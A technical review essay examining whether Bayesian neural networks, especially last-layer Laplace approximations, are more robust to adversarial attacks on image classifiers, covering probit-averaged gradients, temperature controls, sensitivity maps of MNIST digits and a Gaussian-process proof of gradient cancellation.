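Averaging over a finite number of posterior samples can create such a difference near the boundary. If $m=0.1$ and $v=10$, the exact averaged probability is only about 0.01 above one half, while an average over 100 independent samples has a standard deviation of nearly 0.04. More than a third of such sample sets would give the opposite label.

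### Three classes, and Bayesian earlier layers

With three or more classes, the symmetry argument can fail. Suppose class A has a logit fixed at 1, while the logits of B and C are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 100. The MAP network predicts A. When logits are sampled from the posterior, A usually gets most of the probability only if the other two logits are both below 1, which happens in 29% of samples. B and C share the rest about equally, so the averaged probabilities of A, B and C are roughly 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35, and A comes last. If all the logits had the same variance and every pair had the same correlation, averaging would not change the order of the classes.

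*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the common multi-class version of the probit approximation, which divides each logit's mean by a factor based on that logit's variance and ignores correlations between logits. Even in a two-class network with two outputs, this can change a label that the exact average would keep. If the logits have means 3 and 2 and variances 20 and 0, the formula turns the means into 1.01 and 2, making the second class the predicted class. The exact average favors the first, because the difference between the logits has mean 1. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) avoids the intractable softmax integral by training networks with a different output function.

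In practice, a last-layer posterior often changes the predicted labels little. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* reports accuracies for a language model fine-tuned on six two-class text tasks. A last-layer Laplace approximation matched the MAP accuracy to the last reported digit on all six, whereas Monte Carlo dropout changed it on all six. For a larger model trained on multiple-choice questions, the Laplace approximation moved accuracy from 77.7% to 77.6%. Daxberger and colleagues also found that their Laplace approximation kept the MAP network's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, unlike variational inference and a method related to HMC that needs less computation. All these accuracies are for unperturbed inputs. A small change in a decision boundary is more likely to matter under attack, because an attack pushes images towards the boundaries.

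A posterior over the earlier layers can move the boundary even with two classes, because the logit is then not linear in the uncertain weights. Li and colleagues note that the inputs to hidden units beyond the first layer are generally not Gaussian. For example, suppose the logit is 0.5 minus the output of one ReLU unit, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the unit's input is 0 at the MAP weights, the MAP logit is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. Suppose also that the input has mean 0 and standard deviation 3 over the posterior. In half of the samples the unit's output is zero and the logit stays at 0.5, but in the other half the logit falls, often by several points. The averaged probability is about 0.43, so the predicted label changes.

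Kristiadi and colleagues' proof covers a Gaussian over all the layers, but only after they approximate the network as a linear function of its weights around the MAP setting. For a last-layer posterior, this approximation is exact. But, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out, the last-layer version ignores uncertainty about the features and assumes a posterior with a single peak. It therefore cannot represent cancellation between very different weight samples.

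### Saturation and larger gradients

Now hold $v$ constant near an image of class 1 and differentiate the approximate prediction:

$$\nabla_xz=\kappa\,\nabla_xm,\qquad\nabla_xp=\kappa\,\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\nabla_xm,\qquad\nabla_xL=-\kappa\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\nabla_xm$$

Setting $\kappa=1$ gives the MAP network's gradients. With $m=4$ and $v=10$, the effective logit's gradient is 0.45 times the MAP logit's. But the factor multiplying $\nabla_xm$ rises from 0.018 to 0.055 in the probability gradient, and from 0.018 to 0.064 in the magnitude of the loss gradient. The MAP output is saturated, and averaging over the posterior moves the prediction to a steeper part of the logistic curve. The increase in slope outweighs the smaller logit gradient. Numerical integration gives slightly higher factors, 0.060 and 0.069.

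The effect reverses for images where the MAP network gives the correct class a lower probability. At $m=0.5$ with the same variance, the loss factor falls from 0.38 for the MAP network to 0.20 for the Bayesian network. For $v=10$ the crossover is near $m=1.85$, where the MAP network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.86. The Bayesian network has the smaller loss gradient below the crossover and the larger one above it, where most images in an easy digit task fall.

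The increase can be much larger than in this example. In one experiment, Kristiadi and colleagues used the two MNIST digits that were hardest for their network to distinguish. Average confidence on clean test images was 99.9% for the MAP network and 79.4% with a last-layer Laplace approximation. For a correctly classified image with these two confidences, $\kappa$ is about 0.2, and the Bayesian loss gradient is about 40 times as large if $v$ is locally constant. They had tuned the prior variance partly to lower confidence on noise images, so the averaging is strong here, but it would not change the predicted labels.

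### When the variance depends on the input

The variance does depend on the input, through the features. Differentiating $z=\kappa m$ in full gives

$$\nabla_xz=\kappa\,\nabla_xm-\frac{\pi}{16}\,\kappa^3m\,\nabla_xv$$

At $m=4$ and $v=10$, the gradient of the effective logit is $0.45\,\nabla_xm-0.072\,\nabla_xv$. A pixel that changes only the variance affects the averaged prediction but not the MAP prediction. If brightening a pixel lowers $m$ and raises $v$, the two terms reinforce each other. If $v$ rises by more than about 7.7 for each unit that $m$ falls, even the effective logit is more sensitive than the MAP logit.

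The terms can also oppose each other. Suppose a change in the input multiplies all the features, including the constant, by $1+t$. Then $m$ scales by $1+t$ and $v$ by $(1+t)^2$. For small $t$, the effective logit changes by $\kappa^3$ times the change in $m$, and $\kappa^3$ is 0.09 in this example. The table shows how much each output changes per unit change in $m$.

| Network and direction of change | Effective logit | Probability | Size of loss gradient |
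|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Bayesian, $v$ constant | 0.45 | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| Bayesian, all features growing together | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

So the same Bayesian network at the same image can have a larger or smaller loss gradient than the MAP network, depending on the direction. In the last row, dividing the effective logit by its slope also overstates the distance to the boundary, giving $1/\kappa^2$, or 4.9, times the distance that the MAP logit gives. An attacker can avoid this problem by following the gradient of $m$.

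Kristiadi and colleagues analysed the extreme case of multiplying an input by an ever larger number. In a ReLU network, $\sqrt v$ eventually grows at the same rate as the MAP logit, so the effective logit levels off. We can infer little from this about perturbations small enough to leave a digit recognisable.

### Temperature scaling as a control

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant $T$, usually chosen to improve its probabilities on held-out data. If $T=1/\kappa=2.22$, a MAP network with $m=4$ has the same probability and gradients as the Bayesian network in the second row of the table. Temperature scaling doesn't require a posterior or change the predicted labels. If averaging over the posterior does no more to the gradients than a well-chosen temperature does, the gradients are not evidence of a benefit specific to Bayesian inference.

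A useful control is therefore a MAP network whose temperature gives it the same average confidence on clean images as the Bayesian network. In a two-class, last-layer model, any remaining difference comes from how $v(x)$ varies. Kristiadi and colleagues' results for two easily confused CIFAR-100 classes show that the methods can be similar on clean images but differ far from them. Their noise images were random pixels multiplied by 100, well outside the range of real images.

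| Average confidence | MAP | MAP with temperature | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test images | 94.5% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| Noise multiplied by 100 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

Temperature also helps to expose attacks that fail because of rounding. As long as $v$ is constant, $\kappa$ changes the length of the loss gradient but not the signs of its components, so FGSM should produce the same perturbation for both networks. But at $m=20$, 32-bit arithmetic typically rounds the MAP network's probability to 1, and the computed loss gradient is zero. With $v=10$, the Bayesian network's effective logit is 9.0 and its computed gradient is nonzero. An attack could then succeed against the Bayesian network and fail against the MAP network, although the same perturbation would fool both.

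*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier on which 100 steps of PGD were ineffective because almost every component of the loss gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made the estimate of its robustness much more accurate. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same kind of false robustness in language classifiers with badly miscalibrated confidence, and recommend adjusting the temperature during every robustness test. Another remedy, used in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), is to attack the difference between logits directly, with a method whose result does not depend on their scale.

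## What sensitivity maps of handwritten digits show

A sensitivity map is an image showing how strongly a classifier's output responds to changes in each input pixel. Li and colleagues made such maps for their digit classifier, once as a MAP network and once with a last-layer Laplace approximation. The Bayesian maps looked cleaner, which the researchers took as a sign of greater robustness to input perturbations. But with only two classes, the labels from two such networks match on every perturbed image, so a difference in robust accuracy cannot explain any difference between their maps.

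### Learning how much noise each pixel tolerates

The most common kind of sensitivity map colours each pixel by the input gradient of a logit. Li and colleagues instead measured how much random noise they could add to each pixel before the loss rose. They replaced an image $x$ with a Gaussian distribution centred on its pixel values, with covariance $C$, and adjusted $C$ separately for each image. A pixel's variance can grow large if the classifier hardly responds to that pixel, but has to stay small if a small change there would alter the prediction.

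Li and colleagues calculated the effect of a given $C$ in a single pass, rather than running many noisy copies of the image through the network. Their method builds on work by Petersen and colleagues on deterministic networks. A linear layer turns Gaussian inputs into Gaussian outputs, whose mean and covariance follow from the layer's weights. They replaced each ReLU with its tangent at the mean input, so a unit passes its noise on unchanged if its mean input is positive and blocks it if its mean input is negative. In the Bayesian network, the uncertain last-layer weights add their own variance to the logits. The probit approximation then converts the logits' means and variances into class probabilities.

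From these probabilities they computed the cross-entropy, which is the loss $L$ used so far, and adjusted the covariances to lower

$$\sum_n\Big[L\big(\mathcal N(x_n,C_n),y_n\big)-\mathcal H\big(\mathcal N(x_n,C_n)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If $C$ is diagonal, the noise is independent across pixels, and the entropy is $\tfrac12\sum_i\log s_i$ plus a constant, where $s_i$ is the noise variance of pixel $i$. The entropy term pushes the noise as high as possible on every pixel, while the cross-entropy term keeps it low on the pixels that matter. The search stopped once the loss had risen by a set amount.

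### The link between tolerated noise and gradients

Suppose a two-class MAP network classifies an image correctly, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to pixel $i$. If the logits are close to linear over the range of the noise, the variance of the logit difference due to the noise is $\sum_i s_ig_i^2$. For small noise, the loss then rises by $b\sum_i s_ig_i^2$, where $b$ depends on the network's confidence but is the same for every pixel. The rise is thus quadratic in the standard deviation of the noise.

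Suppose the loss may rise by at most $\tau$. The noise with the highest entropy then satisfies $1/(2s_i)=\lambda b g_i^2$ for every pixel, with a single Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The product $s_ig_i^2$ is therefore the same everywhere, and for 784 pixels

$$s_i=\frac{\tau}{784\,b\,g_i^2}$$

The tolerated variance is inversely proportional to the squared gradient. A pixel with a gradient of 0.1 can tolerate a hundred times the variance, or ten times the standard deviation, of a pixel with a gradient of 1. In this idealised case, the learned noise contains the same information about each pixel as the absolute gradient of the logit difference.

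A last-layer posterior changes the formula. Let $J_i$ be the derivative of the last hidden layer's outputs with respect to pixel $i$, so that $g_i=w_{\text{MAP}}^\top J_i$. With $v(x)$ and $\Sigma$ as in the previous section, the propagation rules of Li and colleagues give the logit difference a total variance of

$$v(x)+\sum_i s_i\big(g_i^2+J_i^\top\Sigma J_i\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the posterior average of the squared gradient. It is never smaller than the MAP network's $g_i^2$, so gradients do not cancel in this calculation. But averaging over the posterior can reduce the contrast between pixels. Suppose two pixels have MAP gradients of 0.1 and 0.01, and both gradients have a standard deviation of 0.1 over the posterior. The squared MAP gradients are 0.01 and 0.0001, a ratio of 100 to 1. The Bayesian values are 0.02 and 0.0101, a ratio of about 2 to 1. The Bayesian map would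 look much more even, although both values are higher than in the MAP map.

The overall level of tolerated noise also depends on confidence. In the earlier example, the MAP logit is 4 and the weight-induced variance is 10. If the loss is allowed to rise by 0.1, then under the probit approximation the MAP network reaches this limit when the noise adds a variance of 6.9 to the logit difference. The Bayesian network reaches it at 13.7, so it seems to tolerate about twice as much noise, but a temperature of 2.22 would give the MAP network the same tolerance without changing its labels.

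The published search may also end far from the inverse-square law. Under the objective above, a pixel's variance stops growing only when that pixel alone adds 0.5 to the loss, but Li and colleagues stopped the search when all the pixels together had added 0.1. In the small-noise regime, the entropy term therefore pushes every variance up at least five times as hard as the loss term pushes it down throughout the search. The final variances depend on their starting values and the optimiser as well as the gradients, and they probably understate the differences between pixels.

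### What Li and colleagues reported

For the digits 0 and 8, the largest sensitivities were generally in the middle of the image, and for 6 they were in the upper right corner. These locations make sense because a crossing in the middle distinguishes an 8 from a 0, and a 6 usually lacks the upper-right stroke that 0 and 8 have. The Bayesian network showed "less spurious sensitivities across the pixels" than the MAP network. The main text concludes that including all sources of uncertainty can make a sensitivity analysis easier to interpret. The claim about robustness appears in a figure caption in the appendix.

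The main text and the appendix describe the experiment differently.

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Three classes: 0, 6 and 8 | Text: 0 and 8. Caption: binary tasks, "0/6/8" |
| Noise covariance | Diagonal | Full |
| Rise in loss that ends the search | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The number of classes matters most, because the last-layer posterior could have changed labels only if there were three.

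The appendix gives a weight decay of $10^{-5}$ and 50 epochs of training, with about 700 optimisation steps for a typical map. Li and colleagues held out 0.1% of the training data for validation, which is about 12 images for two digits or 18 for three, since MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images per digit. In their other experiments they fitted a factor that scales the predictive variance, but they do not say whether they used it for the maps. Such a factor would change the Bayesian network's confidence, much as a temperature does.

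The evidence consists of example images. Li and colleagues do not say how many images they examined, and they report no numerical measure of spurious sensitivity and no results from repeated training runs. They did not attack the two digit classifiers or test their accuracy on noisy images. The captions give a colour range, but the paper gives no formula for converting a learned variance into a plotted sensitivity, so it is unclear how much of the visible difference depends on scaling.

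Repeated runs would help because a gradient map varies with the details of training. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that their plain gradient maps of the same test image were much less consistent than smoothed ones. The MAP and Bayesian digit classifiers share their earlier layers, which removes some of this variation, but another training run might still show a smaller difference or none.

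The same paper comes closest to testing robustness in a separate experiment with a ten-digit classifier, in which Li and colleagues rotated the MNIST test images by up to 180 degrees. As the angle grew, their Bayesian predictions had a lower loss than the MAP predictions, but all the methods had similar accuracy.

### Which sensitivities are spurious

A sensitivity map alone cannot show which sensitivities are spurious. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) divides an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is independent of the class. In a picture of a cat or a dog, the animal may be the signal and the background the distractor. The paper points out that ordinary MNIST has no distractors in this sense, because the whole digit is predictive and the background is zero.

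A good digit classifier should be sensitive to some blank pixels. The centre of a 0 is blank, for example, but filling it in could turn the digit into an 8. Sensitivity in a far corner of the image is harder to justify. In less clear cases, whether the sensitivity looks spurious depends on the viewer's idea of how the digits differ.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a dataset designed so that the informative part of each image is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains an MNIST digit, and the other a square patch that carries no information about the class. The logit gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks, while those of networks trained to withstand $\ell_2$ attacks highlighted only the digit.

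Shah and colleagues attribute the extra highlights to what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where digits appear in other images. These highlights are misleading if used to explain a single prediction, but they may still reflect real sensitivity, since drawing a digit in one of those places could well change the output. A map without them is easier to read but may be a less complete record of the network's sensitivity.

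They also ranked pixels by the size of the logit gradient on four standard image datasets, then retrained networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. If large gradients mark useful pixels, networks retrained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate. This assumption could fail badly for ordinary networks, but it held reasonably well for adversarially trained ones.

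### Changing the map without changing the classifier

Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function to every logit changes the logit gradients but no prediction. One could therefore make an ordinary classifier's logit-gradient map clean or messy without changing its robust accuracy. They also proposed that such maps have recognisable structure because the logits implicitly model what images of each class look like, so the gradients describe how an image would become more typical of its class. In their experiments, training that improved this implicit model made the maps more structured, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.0% to 72.2%. The clarity of a logit-gradient map may thus depend on something other than how well the network classifies.

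Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change even a learned-noise map, because the common multi-class probit formula scales each logit according to its own variance. Under input noise, the added function changes these variances and therefore the approximate probabilities. The last-layer posterior includes such shifts. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no prediction, so the training data do not constrain that direction, and only the prior limits how far the posterior spreads along it. If the three-class maps used this formula, part of the difference between them may come from variation that has no effect on exact predictions.

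SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, cleans a map without touching the network. It adds Gaussian noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting gradients of the class score $f_k$:

$$\hat M_k(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\nabla_xf_k(x+\eta_j),\qquad\eta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies brought little further change. The average looks cleaner because the gradient's short-range fluctuations partly cancel. However, the classifier keeps its original weights, so it makes the same mistakes under attack. Ye and Farnia proved bounds showing that heavier smoothing makes maps more stable when the training data change. Heavier smoothing can also move the maps further from the original gradient.

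In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) added noise to the weights instead of the image. They multiplied each trained weight by a random factor with mean 1, computed a map for each perturbed network and averaged the maps. They describe this as a crude approximation to a posterior that is wider than the true one. The noise lowered the perturbed networks' accuracy above chance by about 5%. On MNIST digits placed over photographs, the method made the map more stable and better at picking out the digit.

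| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Change in map under small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.022 |
| Both combined | 0.84 | 0.015 |

All four rows are for the same trained networks. Averaging over weights made the maps more than three times as stable, but the predictions still came from the original weights. A cleaner map from a Bayesian network could also be a result of this averaging.

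Display choices also make the maps harder to interpret. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels often have much larger gradients than the others, which can make the rest of the map almost black. They recommend capping values at about the 99th percentile, which affects the top eight pixels of an MNIST image. If the MAP network has more outliers than the Bayesian network, using a shared colour scale can give the opposite impression from using a separate scale for each map. Some methods also multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness, which hides any sensitivity in the digit's black background.

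In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests for methods that produce such maps. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. The second trains a new network on randomly permuted labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. In both cases the map should change, because the network lacks the learned relationship between inputs and correct labels that the map is supposed to explain.

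Plain gradient maps changed substantially both when the network's weights were randomized and when it was trained on random labels. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients at ReLU units, produced nearly the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Methods that multiply gradients by pixel brightness still showed the outline of an MNIST 0 after training on random labels, because the outline was already in the image. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

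A learned-noise map would probably pass both tests, since it depends on gradients. Passing would show that the map reflects the trained weights, but not that a network with a cleaner map is more robust.

### Clean maps after adversarial training

The best argument for reading robustness from a map comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has altered. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, explain why this makes the map sparse. By the first-order bound given earlier, training against small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations is close to adding a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, and this penalty drives many small entries towards zero.

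*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports the same effect with randomised smoothing instead of adversarial training. Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the input. Changing an image along the smoothed classifier's gradients to raise the score of a class makes the image resemble that class, whereas doing the same with an ordinary network only makes the image grainy. Both results show clear gradients in robust classifiers, but the digit experiment relies on the reverse inference, that a classifier with clear gradients is robust.

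Srinivas and colleagues proved an equivalence that works in both directions, but it concerns relative robustness. They assume that images lie on a data manifold, a set of possible inputs with fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. The gradient of a class output then has a part $g_\parallel$ along the manifold and an orthogonal part $g_\perp$ pointing away from it. For very small Gaussian noise, the share of the squared output change that comes from off-manifold noise is

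$$\rho=\frac{\lVert g_\perp\rVert_2^2}{\lVert g_\parallel\rVert_2^2+\lVert g_\perp\rVert_2^2}$$

A small $\rho$ means that the gradient lies mostly along the manifold. If network A has gradient lengths of 1 along the manifold and 0.1 away from it, $\rho$ is about 0.01. If network B has a length of 0.01 for both, $\rho$ is 0.5. Network A has the cleaner map, but network B responds a tenth as much to off-manifold changes and a hundredth as much to changes along the manifold. If the two outputs are equally far from changing the label, network B is more robust to small perturbations.

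Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse. They added a training penalty that made the network's gradients point towards images of the target class, or match gradients taken from an image-generating model. Although trained without attacked images, the network became much more robust to PGD than an ordinarily trained one, and networks with better-aligned gradients were more robust. Adding the penalty to adversarial training improved robustness further.

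This is evidence that making gradients meaningful can make a network more robust. It applies less well to the digit experiment, because the penalty changed all the weights during training, while a last-layer Laplace approximation leaves the earlier layers fixed. The standard for a good gradient also differs, since Ganz and colleagues checked whether a large targeted change added recognisable features of the target class, which is a stricter test than whether a map has few scattered bright pixels.

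### Relevance maps under attack

An experiment that did attack the networks is reported by Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backwards through the network until each pixel has a share of it. For a Bayesian network they averaged the maps of the posterior samples. Their stability score is the proportion of the $k$ most relevant pixels that stay among the top $k$ after an attack:

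$$\frac{\big|\mathrm{Top}_k(R(x))\cap\mathrm{Top}_k(R(\tilde x))\big|}{k}$$

where $R(x)$ is the map of the clean image and $R(\tilde x)$ that of the attacked one. For two random sets of 100 pixels on an MNIST image, the expected score would be 0.13.

The experiments used FGSM and PGD, with perturbations of up to 0.25, to attack 500 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The Bayesian networks used HMC or variational inference, with 10, 50 or 100 posterior samples, and each had a deterministic counterpart of the same architecture. In one MNIST example where the attack changed neither network's label, the deterministic map scored 0.58 and the Bayesian map 0.93 with $k=100$. Across the test images, the Bayesian scores for the final prediction were close to 1 and rose with the number of samples. The deterministic scores were much lower, especially for the ten most relevant pixels.

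The result is better supported than Li and colleagues' digit comparison because it uses a numerical score, many images and two inference methods. But the baseline is a deterministic network with no stated prior, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of averaging from that of the prior. It also lacks a control, such as NoiseGrad, that averages maps without changing the predictions.

A high score can also result from a failed attack. Carbone and colleagues attacked the Bayesian networks by following the mean of the samples' loss gradients, which can be a poor guide to the averaged prediction. FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged if that mean is exactly zero there, and if it is zero everywhere, the two maps are identical and the score is 1. The gap was also much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the Bayesian version of a deeper network brought only a marginal improvement in both kinds of robustness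 in preliminary tests. Carbone and colleagues suggest this may be due to a poor approximation of the posterior.

Their scatter plots compare the stability of each image's map with the stability of its prediction. In the deterministic networks, map stability was about the same for vulnerable and robust images, and maps were unstable even when the attack had barely changed the softmax output. In the Bayesian networks, the two kinds of stability were strongly correlated. A point-estimate network can therefore have an unstable map and a stable prediction for the same image, so comparing its maps with Bayesian ones may exaggerate any difference in robust accuracy.

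Averaging maps can also hide differences between posterior samples. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) gives an example from electrical signals. Three samples all correctly identified a combination of flicker and a voltage sag, but they differed in whether the flicker, the sag or both drove the decision. An averaged map would show some relevance in both places, even if a given sample relied on only one.

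### A more informative digit test

A better version of the digit experiment would first define spurious sensitivity in a measurable way. Each image could have a second block beside the 0, 6 or 8, with varying patterns that carry no information about the class. Unlike in BlockMNIST, this block would never contain a digit, which would rule out feature leakage from other images. Spurious sensitivity would be the share of the squared gradient of the logit difference that falls in the irrelevant block, calculated for every test image before anyone chooses a colour scale. For the Bayesian network, the log-odds of the averaged prediction would replace the logit difference.

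Researchers could train 20 MAP networks from different random starting weights and fit a last-layer Laplace approximation to each, keeping the prior variance used in training. Comparing the measure between each network and its approximation would show whether the cleaner map recurs. Controls would help to identify its cause.

| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| MAP network with matched temperature | Whether lower confidence explains the map |
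| NoiseGrad map of the MAP network | How clean a map can become with no change in predictions |
| Last-layer Gaussian with equal variance in all directions | Whether the shape of the posterior matters |
| Adversarially trained network | Whether the measure responds to a known gain in robustness |
| Network trained without weight decay | How much the prior contributes |

The robustness measurements would use the same test images. PGD should attack the log-odds of the averaged prediction at several $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ radii, and every network should also classify the images made to fool the others. If images made against the MAP network fool the Bayesian network more often than images made against the Bayesian network itself, the attack on the Bayesian network is too weak. With about 2,900 MNIST test images of the three digits, if a MAP network and its Bayesian counterpart differ in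 correctness on 2% of the attacked images, the difference in robust accuracy has a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points.

A more direct check is to add noise drawn from the covariance learned for the MAP network to the test images, measure both networks' accuracy, and repeat with the covariance learned for the Bayesian network. If the Bayesian network tolerates more noise at certain pixels, it should stay accurate under noise from its own covariance while the MAP network makes more errors. This test would also reveal any error from treating the network as locally linear.

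The procedure should include a two-class version with only 0 and 8. Both networks have the same robust accuracy in that version, so the difference between their maps gives a baseline. The three-class maps would be evidence of robustness only if they differed by more than this baseline and if, across the 20 pairs, larger drops in spurious sensitivity went with larger gains in robust accuracy.

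## When averaging cancels gradients

With a last-layer Gaussian posterior, the mean logit gradient equals the MAP network's gradient, so averaging cannot cancel it. A posterior over every layer makes cancellation possible, because two sampled networks can agree on all the training images yet respond in opposite ways to a change that no training image contains. Their average may then not respond to that change at all. Carbone and colleagues built a theory of robustness on this idea in 2020. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues proved it for a special case in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

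### Directions that training leaves open

Like the analysis of Srinivas and colleagues, the theory assumes that images lie on a lower-dimensional data manifold. If a network fits the correct output exactly at every point of the manifold, its loss is zero everywhere on it, so any remaining loss gradient must be orthogonal to the manifold. If the manifold filled the whole space around an image, a perfect network would have no loss gradient there. Carbone and colleagues therefore attribute the vulnerability of very accurate networks to the manifold having fewer dimensions than the input space, a condition they consider necessary but not sufficient.

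The output gradient is better to track than the loss gradient. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with the output. For squared error this rate is twice the error, so when the fit is exact, the loss gradient is zero in every direction, for Bayesian and point-estimate networks alike. But the network can still be fragile. If its output changes by 5 per unit of distance from the manifold, a step of 0.2 away from it raises the squared error from 0 to 1. The theorems of Bortolussi and colleagues therefore concern the orthogonal gradient of the output.

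The next step is to show that every such gradient has an opposite. Imagine inputs with two coordinates and data that lie on the horizontal axis, where $x_2=0$. Every function of the form

$$f(x_1,x_2)=h(x_1)+c\,x_2$$

takes the same values on the data, whatever $c$ is. With $c=5$ the vertical gradient is 5, and with $c=-5$ it is −5. The average of the two functions is $h(x_1)$, which ignores $x_2$ altogether.

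For curved manifolds, Bortolussi and colleagues use a lemma from differential geometry to extend the correct function from the manifold to the whole space, with any chosen orthogonal gradient at a given point. A wide enough network can approximate a smooth function and its gradient arbitrarily closely, at least if its activation functions are smooth and bounded, which excludes ReLU. So for any network that fits the data and has orthogonal gradient $q$, another fits equally well and has $-q$. The same construction shows that the training data put no limit on the size of $q$, so a point-estimate network could learn the task perfectly and still have a huge orthogonal gradient.

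### Why opposite networks need not cancel

The average gradient can be nonzero even when every network has another with the opposite gradient. Suppose three weight settings fit the data equally well and have orthogonal gradients of 2, 2 and −2. Each has an opposite among the others, but with equal weights the mean is 0.67. For the gradients to cancel, the settings with gradients near 2 must have the same total posterior probability as those with gradients near −2.

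Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that networks which agree on the manifold have the same likelihood, and so receive the same posterior weight if the prior is uninformative. This gives any two such weight settings the same density, but it does not give the two groups of settings the same total probability, as the three-setting example shows. A Gaussian prior can also make the densities unequal, because it favours smaller weights. If the prior standard deviation is 10 and the squared lengths of two weight vectors differ by 200, the longer one has only 37% of the other's prior density. In the journal version of the later paper, which has the same title, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) call the cancellation in the 2020 paper a conjecture.

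An intermediate attempt appears in Carbone's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Interpretability of Neural Networks’ Predictions under Adversarial Attacks*. It assumes infinite data and a flat prior, which stays the same when a fixed function is added to every function it covers. Adding a function that is zero on the manifold but has a slope away from it turns networks with one orthogonal gradient into networks with another. Under a flat prior, all orthogonal gradients are therefore equally probable, so opposite ones should cancel.

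No probability distribution can have the same density at every real number, because its total probability would be infinite. Its mean would also be undefined. A sound proof needs a prior that is a probability distribution, such as a Gaussian.

### The proof for a linear subspace

Bortolussi and colleagues obtained a proof with Gaussian priors by making the network infinitely wide. The output of a one-hidden-layer network is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If the weights are independent Gaussians and the variance of the output weights is inversely proportional to the number of units, this sum becomes Gaussian as the width grows. The network's prior then becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $K(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$.

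Suppose one trains this process on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with numerical targets $y$, and assumes Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the targets. The posterior mean is

$$\bar f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^N\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y$$

where $K_{XX}$ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ do not depend on $x$, so the gradient of $\bar f$ comes entirely from the kernel.

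For a fully connected network, the kernel depends on its two inputs only through the inner products $x^\top x$, $x^\top x_i$ and $x_i^\top x_i$. Now let all the data lie in a linear subspace, which is a flat manifold through the origin, and let $u$ be a unit vector orthogonal to it. The derivative of the kernel in the direction $u$ is

$$u^\top\nabla_xK(x,x_i)=2\,(u^\top x)\,D_1+(u^\top x_i)\,D_2$$

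where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the kernel's derivatives with respect to the first two inner products. Both $x$ and $x_i$ lie in the subspace, so $u^\top x=u^\top x_i=0$ and the whole expression is zero. Every term of $\bar f$ therefore has a zero orthogonal derivative, and so does their sum.

This holds for any number of training points and any noise level, whereas the 2020 argument holds only for infinite data. It also holds for classification, where the posterior mean of the logit is again a weighted sum of the kernel values $K(x,x_i)$.

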